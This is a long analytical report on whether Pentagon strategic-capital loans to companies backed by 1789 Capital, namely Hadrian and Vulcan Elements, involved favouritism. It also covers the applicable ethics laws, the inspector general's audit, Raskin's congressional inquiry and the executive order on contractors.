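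### Comparing similar companies

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor found 40 defense manufacturers of about Hadrian's age and size with no investors linked to the Trump family, and that 10 of them (25 percent) had won large awards since January 2025. Suppose also that 1789 had invested in 12 similar companies and that six of those (50 percent) had won such awards. If each of 1789's companies had only a 25 percent chance, at least six of the 12 would still win about one time in 18, so the difference would suggest influence but not prove it.

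Even a much larger gap could mean only that 1789 was good at choosing companies. The auditor could test this by comparing 1789's companies with others that had the same outside investors, such as Founders Fund or T. Rowe Price, but not 1789. If the other companies did just as well, 1789's involvement probably made no difference.

The auditor could also compare only companies that applied for the same kind of loan. An official who wants to help a connected applicant might approve a weak application, move a good one up the queue, lower the interest rate or ask for less collateral. So the comparison should include how long each application took, what the staff recommended and what terms the borrower got. The most telling result would be that the OSC had turned down another manufacturer because of doubts about hiring similar to those its staff raised about Hadrian.

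Performance Drone Works might be a useful comparison because its OSC loan has a similar justification, but an auditor would first have to check who owns the company. Anduril wouldn't work as a comparison because 1789 also holds a stake in it.

There may be too few similar companies for a firm answer. No other company is known to have asked the OSC for anything close to $15 billion, so the comparison would be more useful for finding a pattern across 1789's investments than for explaining this loan.

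### Which ethics laws apply

The main federal conflict-of-interest law, 18 U.S.C. § 208, makes it a crime for officials to take part in decisions that affect their own finances or those of their spouse, minor children, business partners or outside employer. If the OSC's director or his spouse owned Hadrian shares, he would have to stay out of decisions about the loan unless he received a waiver or qualified for an exemption.

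Section 208 doesn't cover the president or vice president. Even if it did, Trump Jr.'s stake wouldn't count, because the law considers a child's financial interests only if the child is a minor. It places no duty on Trump Jr. himself because he isn't a government official. The Philadelphia Inquirer explains that the president's sons can legally use their political connections to advocate for their companies. As of that article, in August 2026, no evidence had surfaced that either brother had done so inappropriately.

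The executive branch's ethics rules forbid Pentagon employees to give preferential treatment to any private company or person. An official who approved a bad loan to please the president's family could break those rules even if nobody had asked the official to do so. But the usual penalty is workplace discipline, which the official's superiors would normally have to impose.

Bribery law applies to private citizens, but a prosecutor would have to prove that an official acted, or agreed to act, in return for something of value. Evidence that Hadrian sold shares cheaply to 1789 in exchange for a federal contract could support a case, but an official's unspoken hope of pleasing the Trumps would not be enough. Any case against the president would also have to address the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling that presidents have broad immunity for official acts.

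Federal officials, including the president, may not use confidential government information for private profit. Securities law can also apply to an investor who buys shares on an official's improper tip, even when the company isn't listed on a stock exchange. Raskin asserts that 1789's conduct amounts to "clear violations" of several laws, including those on conflicts of interest and insider trading. Evidence of a tip or an exchange of favors would strongly support his claim, but investing before a contract isn't illegal in itself.

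Another federal law requires a company that asks for a large federal loan to tell the agency which registered lobbyists contacted officials about the loan. Congress could ask the Pentagon for Hadrian's declaration, if the company has filed one. The declaration would not include a phone call from a shareholder who isn't a registered lobbyist.

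## The Vulcan Elements loan

Critics who suspect favoritism toward Hadrian often point to Vulcan Elements, a North Carolina company that makes rare-earth magnets. 1789 Capital invested in Vulcan in August 2025, and about three months later the Pentagon announced that it would lend the company $620 million. There is good evidence that the White House asked for the Vulcan loan, but none has come out that it asked for Hadrian's.

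### Navarro's request

A Harvard Business School student started Vulcan in 2023, and the company won its first small defense contracts under President Biden. It opened its first factory in March 2025, when it had raised less than $10 million. That August it announced that it had raised $65 million from investors, led by the investment firm Altimeter Capital. 1789 took a stake of undisclosed size.

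Altimeter had introduced the two companies a month earlier. Vulcan's chief executive, John Maslin, later told congressional staff about meeting 1789, according to a letter from two senior House Democrats (Huffman and Garcia, 2026). Maslin said that when Trump Jr. came up in the conversation, he replied, "I don't want to play that game." The congressmen think he meant political favors. If his account is accurate, both sides knew of the connection before 1789 invested.

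Around September or October, staff at the OSC learned that the White House wanted them to lend to Vulcan. The request came from Peter Navarro, the president's senior counselor for trade and manufacturing, as ProPublica's Faturechi revealed in May 2026 using interviews and Defense Department records. An official told Faturechi that the Pentagon was then considering dozens of companies, and that Vulcan's was the only deal a top presidential aide had initiated. The office usually vets a company for many months, but staff worked late nights to finish Vulcan's review in weeks because they had heard it was a White House priority.

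Navarro is a friend of Trump Jr., who visited him when he was in prison for defying a congressional subpoena. About a week before the deal became public, Trump Jr. had Navarro on his online show to promote a book. They discussed rare earths but didn't mention Vulcan.

The evidence for the request is fairly strong and includes both records and officials' recollections. In an NPR interview, transcribed in KBIA's *White House asked Pentagon to loan money to a company* (2026), Faturechi called the records "quite explicit" but said he couldn't go into much detail about them. It is unclear how the request reached the Pentagon, or whether Navarro framed it as an order or a recommendation. There is no public evidence that Trump Jr. asked Navarro to make it.

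By then, the OSC had stopped relying on open applications. People who have dealt with the office told Faturechi that its new leaders find companies through their own contacts. That makes a suggestion from the White House less unusual than it would have been under Biden. But it also makes favoritism harder to rule out, because the office may have no ranking of applicants to show that Vulcan was the best choice. The head of a tungsten company that had hired a lobbyist to reach the office said much of the process was "who you know". According to Pentagon records, the office had rejected his company.

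### What the parties said

Navarro didn't answer Faturechi's questions before publication, and afterwards called the story "fake news on steroids". The White House said that Navarro and Pentagon officials were working together to secure the supply of critical minerals "at Trump Speed", which sounds more like a defense of his involvement than a denial. The Pentagon said it combined "lightning speed with rigorous diligence".

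Trump Jr.'s spokesperson said he hadn't spoken to Navarro about Vulcan and had "no knowledge about how this deal came together". Vulcan didn't comment at first. In September 2026 it told Axios that it had not asked its investors to help get the loan (Demarest, 2026, *Vulcan supplying rare-earth magnets for Army drone push*). That leaves open whether Vulcan approached the White House itself.

Trump Jr.'s and Vulcan's statements could both be true even if Navarro requested the loan. 1789's investment was public by August, so Navarro could have known the loan would help his friend even if nobody asked him for a favor. Richard Painter, the chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told Faturechi that presidential aides shouldn't intervene in agencies' lending decisions at all, particularly when the president's family stands to gain. On that view, Navarro's request was improper whatever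 his reason.

### Why the Pentagon wants American magnets

Vulcan makes neodymium iron boron magnets, which are very strong for their size. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces CHIPS Incentives Letter of Intent with Vulcan Elements* lists drones, fighter jets, nuclear submarines, satellites and electric vehicles among their uses. China controls most of the difficult work of separating rare earths from the materials they are bonded to, and in 2025 it announced limits on exports of some rare earths.

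Faturechi's most striking example of this dependence is samarium, a metal used in magnets for Tomahawk missiles and F-35 fighters. As of 2025, China produced the world's entire supply. But Vulcan makes a different kind of magnet, so the example supports the general case for reducing dependence on China more than the case for this factory.

The need has grown since the loan was announced. Tang, Funk and Ngowi (2026), in *US faces new pressure to build weapons without China's rare earth magnets*, report that the White House wants contractors to make weapons faster while it tightens the rules against Chinese critical minerals in their components. The Army has also picked Vulcan to supply magnets for SkyFoundry, its program to mass-produce small drones. Demarest reports that this is Vulcan's tenth Defense Department contract.

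The Pentagon's reasons for choosing Vulcan for so large a loan are much less clear. When 1789 invested, Vulcan had about 30 employees and could make roughly 10 metric tons of magnets a year, according to Huffman and Garcia. With the loan, Vulcan and its partner, ReElement Technologies, hoped to reach 10,000 tons a year. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees that dependence on China is a real weakness but suspects that something other than economics or security drove the Vulcan deal.

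The Pentagon could reply that the United States had few magnet makers of any size, so any new supplier would have been a risk. It had already backed MP Materials, and a second supplier would protect it if MP failed. This is a decent argument for lending to a small magnet company, but it doesn't explain why the office had to finish the review in weeks.

### How much Vulcan's value rose

The estimate that Vulcan's valuation rose tenfold, from about $200 million to about $2 billion, is somewhat uncertain. The lower figure comes from Bloomberg, and Faturechi doesn't name a source for the higher one. Vulcan is private, so its shares have no daily market price to check either figure against.

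Huffman and Garcia, citing Axios, put the August 2025 valuation at $250 million. Bloomberg's figure may be the valuation before the $65 million investment and Axios's the valuation after it, since subtracting $65 million from $250 million leaves $185 million.

The higher starting figure is probably the right one for 1789, because the firm bought its shares as part of that $65 million. Its stake would then have grown about eightfold, not tenfold. The increase would be smaller still if Vulcan later sold more shares. For example, if the $2 billion included $500 million from new investors, the August shares would have risen sixfold. A letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026) gives the increase as "as much as 90 percent", which appears to be an arithmetic error, since a rise from $200 million to $2 billion is 900 percent.

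Vulcan's value very probably rose several times over, but "tenfold" is a rough estimate. The loan may not have caused all of the rise, because China's export limits made every American magnet company more attractive to investors.

The government is due to share in any gains. The Commerce Department agreed to take $50 million of Vulcan's equity in return for a $50 million incentive, and the Pentagon said in its release that it will receive warrants from the company. The OSC has already negotiated a deal that includes warrants, despite the dispute over its power to own shares. No report on the Hadrian talks mentions warrants.

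### Where the loan stands

Vulcan and the Commerce Department announced the deal on 3 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Looks to Invest in Rare-Earth Firms in Race With China* (2025). The Pentagon's release followed on 21 November and didn't list the loan's conditions in detail.

A year later, the Pentagon has not announced that Vulcan has met the loan's conditions. MiningMX's *Trump-backed mining deals face scrutiny after Democrat gains* (2026) still called the loan a conditional commitment in November. Follow the Grift's *Pentagon loan commitment to Vulcan Elements* (2026), an entry on an openly partisan site critical of the Trump family, says nobody has reported a payment. The site's writers would have good reason to mention one. The Pentagon could still have paid some of the money without announcing it.

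Vulcan was still building its 1.1-million-square-foot plant in Benson, North Carolina, in September 2026, so it is presumably nowhere near 10,000 tons a year.

ReElement, which was supposed to supply Vulcan with purified rare earths, has dropped out of its half of the deal. After the Pentagon announced an $80 million conditional loan to ReElement, officials doing due diligence came to doubt its revenue projections and its ability to scale up. ReElement stopped pursuing the loan in July 2026 (Mishra, *ReElement withdraws from $80m Pentagon loan process*, 2026). Days later the Pentagon invested $25 million in it instead (South China Morning Post, *Pentagon invests US$25 million into rare earths start-up ReElement Technologies*, 2026). Pentagon staff could evidently still raise serious doubts about a deal the White House had wanted. But it would have been better to find these problems before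 announcing the loan, and a months-long review might have found them.

Vulcan has received other federal money. *A Donald Trump Jr.-Linked Company Didn’t Meet Requirements for Government Money* (Faturechi, 2026) reported on 4 December that the Commerce Department had paid Vulcan $35 million of the $50 million incentive in September. To qualify, Vulcan was supposed to spend $50 million on certain equipment. It had spent about $42 million, and the department waived the rest. An official who knew of many similar grants had never seen a company miss a spending requirement and still get paid in full.

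Vulcan had found cheaper and more efficient equipment, according to the waiver documents described in EconoTimes' *ProPublica Reports $35 Million Commerce Payment to Trump Jr.-Linked Vulcan* (2026). Vulcan says it came in under budget and got twice the planned capacity. If so, making it spend another $8 million would have been pointless, but the department could have reduced its payment. The same share of the lower cost would have been about $29 million, saving taxpayers almost $6 million.

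Nobody has reported that the White House requested the waiver. In *Feds Waived Rules to Pay Trump Jr.-Linked Firm Millions*, Ornedo (2026) writes that Painter raised the possibility that the department showed favoritism without being asked. The department may instead have wanted to reward a company for saving money.

### Vulcan and Hadrian compared

| | Vulcan | Hadrian |
|---|---|---|
| 1789's first reported investment | August 2025 | July 2025 |
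| Leader of that funding round | Altimeter Capital | Founders Fund and Lux Capital |
| Loan | $620 million | Up to $15 billion |
| Loan compared with the valuation before it | 2.5 to 3 times | About 1.9 times |
| Employees | Fewer than 50 when the Pentagon announced the loan | 382 in February 2026 |
| Origin of the proposal | Navarro's request, according to records and officials | Hadrian, according to a White House official |
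| Length of review | Weeks | Unknown |
| Staff doubts | About its partner, after the commitment | About Hadrian itself, before any commitment |
| Status in early December 2026 | Conditional, with no reported payment | Under discussion |

1789 invested in both Hadrian and Vulcan Elements before the loans became public, though it didn't lead either company's round. Both companies wanted the same office to lend them more than their recent valuations by investors, and both planned to use the money to grow enormously.

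The most important difference between the two loans is how they were proposed. ProPublica has records of a White House request for Vulcan. The only public account of how the Hadrian proposal began comes from a White House official, who said the company approached the Pentagon. The official had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because an office that finds companies through personal contacts would probably listen to a manufacturer with large Navy and Army contracts.

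The review of Hadrian's loan may also differ from that of Vulcan's. Pentagon staff have put doubts about Hadrian in writing, and the department says the talks are at an early stage, whereas Vulcan received its commitment within weeks. The office also has a new director, David Lorch, who took over in November 2025, after Navarro's request had reached the staff.

### How far the Vulcan case applies to Hadrian

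The Vulcan case does show that a senior White House aide was willing to ask the Pentagon to lend to one of 1789's companies.

The case's further relevance to Hadrian depends on why Navarro made the request. If he wanted to help a friend, he or someone else in the White House might do the same for Hadrian. The case is much less relevant if he simply wanted more American magnets, because Hadrian machines metal parts, although manufacturing is also part of Navarro's job.

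The official's count of dozens of companies helps only a little in judging whether friendship explains the choice of Vulcan, because Navarro wouldn't have chosen at random. Suppose there were 40 companies, two with ties to Trump Jr. and four that made magnets, including Vulcan (the numbers are invented). An aide choosing at random would pick a connected company only 5 percent of the time, which would make friendship look like the better explanation. But if Navarro wanted a magnet maker, he had a one in four chance of picking Vulcan without caring who owned it.

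The same count suggests that top aides rarely made direct requests, at least in the autumn of 2025. Trump Jr. also owns shares in Unusual Machines, a drone parts maker that the OSC was reviewing in May 2026, and Faturechi reported no White House request on its behalf. A company's link to Trump Jr. is not enough to conclude that the White House requested its loan.

Investigators therefore have good reason to look closely at how the Hadrian talks began, but they can't infer from the Vulcan case what they will find. The case is probably more useful for estimating how long a loan takes. More than a year after the announcement, there is still no report that Vulcan has received any of the $620 million. If the Pentagon signed a commitment with Hadrian in early 2027 and payment took as long, Hadrian would get no money before 2028, the year the OSC's power to make new loans expires.

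## The audit and the congressional inquiry

On 20 November 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, announced an audit of awards to defense startups. Representative Jamie Raskin wrote to Hadrian on 23 November as part of an inquiry into 1789 Capital, a Hadrian investor. ProPublica did not reveal the loan talks until 24 November, so both investigators may need to widen their work to cover the loan.

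### What the auditors will examine

According to the announcement, which Dewey quotes, the auditors will check whether the Pentagon followed the law when it issued awards, including its "controls for preventing improper influence and safeguarding nonpublic information". Controls on influence include rules on when officials must recuse themselves. Controls on information should stop an official from telling an investor about a loan before it is public, while the borrower's shares are still cheap.

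The auditors will pick a sample from contracts, loans, equity investments and "other transactions" (flexible agreements outside the ordinary purchasing rules), giving priority to the largest. They also want to cover every armed service and several industries, such as rare earths, drones and rocketry.

The proposed Hadrian loan probably can't be in the sample today because it is unsigned and therefore not yet an award. The auditors could still learn a good deal about the proposal by choosing Hadrian's $900 million Navy contract, which is large enough to be a priority, or one of the OSC's existing commitments, which would test the office considering the loan. They could also add the loan if the Pentagon signed it during the audit. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General said when announcing another project that it might revise that project's objective as the work proceeded.

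An audit of controls can leave critics' main question unanswered. If the auditors found that the OSC keeps no record of calls from the White House, that would be a serious weakness, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had called about Hadrian.

The inspector general has much better access than Congress. By law he can see the Pentagon's records without a subpoena, and he can subpoena documents from companies. But he has no authority over the White House, and the president can fire him.

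### The request from August

On 4 August 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal and Tammy Duckworth and Representative Robert Garcia asked the inspector general, Platte Moring, to investigate. They asked him to identify every award since January 2025 to a company affiliated with the Trump family, and whether officials had shared nonpublic information with outside investors (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Hadrian's contracts are one of the 14 matters they listed. According to the letter, the Army's initial payment to Hadrian was $39.2 million, about half the contract's full value.

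This letter probably contributed to the audit. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Audit Targets 'Improper Influence' Risks After Trump Sons-Linked Firms Secured $3.2B* (2026) reports that the audit followed lawmakers' concerns about corruption, and its attention to nonpublic information closely matches their request. But Moring's office sometimes names the request that prompted a project, as it did for a review of domestic troop deployments, and the passages Dewey quotes don't mention one. Others had also complained. Garcia sent his own letter in May (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2026), and the watchdog group CREW filed a complaint about the Vulcan loan.

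Moring had turned down four earlier requests from Democrats, including one about the jet that Qatar gave the president, so he doesn't open an investigation whenever they ask. The audit he announced is also broader than the one they wanted, because it covers defense startups in general. This could make it more useful, since auditors could compare companies linked to the Trumps with companies that aren't, provided they record who owns each one.

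Some details in the lawmakers' letter are unreliable. It dates the Vulcan commitment to August 2025, the month 1789 invested, but the Pentagon announced the commitment in November. The letter's $3.2 billion total is also hard to reconcile with its list. SpaceX and Anduril account for all but about $100 million, so the total can't include Hadrian's full Navy contract or Vulcan's loan. It may count only money the government had already committed.

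The lawmakers say they had already asked the Pentagon about the OSC's loans in a January letter. The department replied in March that the office was "committed to upholding the highest ethical standards", but gave little explanation of how.

### Raskin's letters

Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, opened his inquiry in August with a letter to 1789 Capital. According to the committee's Democrats, he demanded the firm's communications with federal officials, records about its relationship with Trump Jr. and the research it did before investing. He also told the firm to preserve messages sent through encrypted apps. Its lawyers replied in September that the firm "welcomes legitimate congressional oversight" but would not be "held hostage to political gamesmanship", Swenson reports. One of the lawyers, Bill Burck, says Raskin never answered.

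The November letters went to Hadrian and three other companies in which, Raskin says, 1789 invested with "serendipitous timing":

- Hadrian won its Navy and Army contracts in March 2026, after 1789 invested in 2025.
- Juul, which makes e-cigarettes, got permission in July 2025 to keep selling them, four months after 1789 took a stake.
- Polymarket runs a market where people bet on events. The Justice Department and a financial regulator closed investigations into it in July 2025, after 1789 had invested.
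- GrabAGun sells firearms online. It went public with 1789's help and put Trump Jr. on its board before the government proposed making it easier to ship guns to people's homes.

Raskin asked each company for two years of communications with 1789, along with other documents. Those two years cover every known 1789 investment in Hadrian and at least part of the company's loan discussions. Swenson's account of the letters doesn't mention a loan, but Dewey quotes Raskin as wanting to know how far the companies "benefited, or stand to benefit" from government decisions. A loan under negotiation would fit "stand to benefit."

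GrabAGun called the allegations baseless and said the whole firearms industry knew the rules were under review. Juul said it was studying the letter and intended to cooperate. Hadrian and Polymarket did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

GrabAGun's answer is reasonable, since an investor doesn't need a tip to bet on a change that everybody expects. The emails Raskin wants could test it. If they show 1789's staff discussing a decision only in terms of public news, his theory would look weaker. But his own publicity presents the matter as settled. The subtitle of House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Demands Records From Four Companies* (2026) says the administration acted "All to Boost Don Jr.'s Conflict-Plagued Portfolio".

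### What changes in January

The companies can ignore these letters until Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Raskin expects to become chairman of the Judiciary Committee, and he could then demand the same documents by subpoena. Committees could also hold hearings and call Chris Power, OSC director David Lorch or Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg to testify under oath.

*Congressional Subpoenas*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight (Armstrong, Hariharan and colleagues, 2026), describes the subpoena power as broad but subject to constitutional and procedural limits. Courts require a legislative purpose, so a committee can't investigate simply to punish someone. That purpose should be easy to show for the Hadrian loan, because Congress has to decide whether to renew the OSC's lending power before it expires in October 2028.

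If Hadrian refused a subpoena, the House could vote to hold it in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would decide whether to prosecute. The House could sue instead, but that is slow. It subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021.

Congress also controls spending, so Democrats could refuse the $20 billion that the Pentagon has requested for the OSC's lending program, and the president couldn't veto that refusal. But the office might still be able to lend to Hadrian with the authority and money it already has, if officials estimated the loan's cost to be low enough.

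Taking away existing authority would require a new law. Trump could veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would need many Republican votes. Democrats would do better to attach a condition to a defense bill he wanted to sign, such as requiring 60 days' notice before the OSC closes any loan above $1 billion. Republicans who dislike the government picking companies might support that condition, since it wouldn't mention the Trump family.

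Lawmakers have already proposed an amendment to the 2027 defense policy bill that would create a code of conduct for OSC employees, according to the August letter. The Senate Armed Services Committee also considered barring the office from buying equity in companies in which the president's family has a stake. That ban would not stop a loan to Hadrian, but it might prevent the government from taking shares in return.

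### The order to contractors

Late on 20 November, the day of the audit announcement, Trump issued an executive order requiring federal contractors to consult the administration about congressional inquiries, coordinate "appropriate responses" and withhold any communications the White House considers privileged, according to NPR's *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). A company that disobeys could lose its contracts and be barred from future work. The order covers tens of thousands of contractors and subcontractors, including Hadrian.

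Executive privilege lets a president keep some information from Congress and the courts to protect confidential deliberations. The White House says it needs the order because congressional leaders have been "harassing private companies". Raskin calls the order "blatantly unlawful" and says contractors have a "duty and a right to speak truthfully when Congress calls".

The part about consultation is easier to defend than the rest. The government may have given Hadrian confidential information, and it has a fair interest in learning that Congress wants it. But an executive order can't cancel a valid subpoena, and threatening to end a company's contracts for handing over documents that aren't privileged looks much more like obstruction. The strength of a privilege claim would also vary with the document:

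- A memo advising the president about the loan would have the strongest claim.
- The OSC staff's written doubts about Hadrian are internal deliberations too, but they are further from the president, and a court might weigh Congress's need for them more heavily.
- Emails in which Hadrian negotiates with the OSC are harder to call internal, because Hadrian is an outside party pursuing its own interests.
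- Emails between Hadrian and 1789 are between two private companies. They could be privileged only where they repeat something confidential from the government, if at all.

Hadrian can't claim executive privilege. Armstrong and colleagues report that a federal appeals court has ruled that only the president or someone he authorizes may claim it. The defendant in that case was Peter Navarro, the adviser who requested the Vulcan loan. If the White House told Hadrian to keep quiet without formally asserting privilege, Hadrian would have a weak defense against a contempt charge.

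The law professor Tillipman (2026), in *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority*, describes contractors' choice as one between "an existential risk to their business today and contempt proceedings tomorrow". For Hadrian, the risk to its business is much larger, because much of the Navy's $900 million is probably still to come and the loan would depend on the same administration. Prosecution is a more distant risk, but prosecutors generally have five years to bring a contempt charge, so the next administration could still prosecute if Hadrian defied a subpoena in 2027.

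Raskin may be able to get around the order by asking 1789 for its emails with Hadrian, since both companies should have copies. The order wouldn't cover an investment firm with no federal contracts of its own. It concerns inquiries from Congress, so it shouldn't prevent Hadrian from answering the inspector general.

Officials face a similar restriction. NPR reports that White House counsel Will Scharf has told agencies to get his office's approval before anyone agrees to appear before Congress.

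### Records that could settle the disputes

| Disputed question | Most useful records | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the loan, and who would owe it? | The application and draft terms | OSC, Hadrian |
| Who proposed it, and when? | The first emails, calendars and meeting notes | OSC, Hadrian, White House |
| Did officials answer the staff's doubts? | Successive drafts of the staff's review | OSC |
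| Did 1789 know about the loan or push for it? | Emails and papers sent to investors | Hadrian, 1789 |
| How much of Hadrian does 1789 own? | The list of shareholders | Hadrian, 1789 |
| Does the loan meet the 80 percent and dual-use rules? | The lawyers' analysis | OSC |
| Can the factories perform as promised? | Delivery, rejection and cost records | Hadrian, its customers |

Hadrian could quickly answer the ownership question with a one-page document. The drafts of the staff's review may be the most revealing records, because they would show whether the doubts disappeared after Hadrian produced a better hiring plan or after a senior official called. The inspector general is much more likely than Congress to see the drafts soon.

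### Whether the loan could close first

Neither the audit nor Raskin's inquiry requires the Pentagon to delay the loan. Such audits often take a year or more, so the inspector general may not report before late 2027, although he can warn of an urgent problem earlier. Raskin could send subpoenas in January and might have documents by the spring if the companies cooperated. If they fought the subpoenas in court, the case could outlast the OSC's lending authority, which ends in 2028.

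The Pentagon could sign a conditional commitment with Hadrian well before the audit is finished, since Vulcan's took only weeks to review. A binding loan agreement would probably take longer, but it could also come before the audit ends. Since the Pentagon can notify the defense committees after signing, a committee that waited for official notice would probably be too late to stop the loan.

If the OSC paid out the loan in stages, later findings could still affect how much Hadrian received. But the office could stop payments only for reasons written into the agreement. One such reason could be that Hadrian had concealed contacts with officials about the loan, and members of Congress could ask for that clause now, before there is an agreement to sign.
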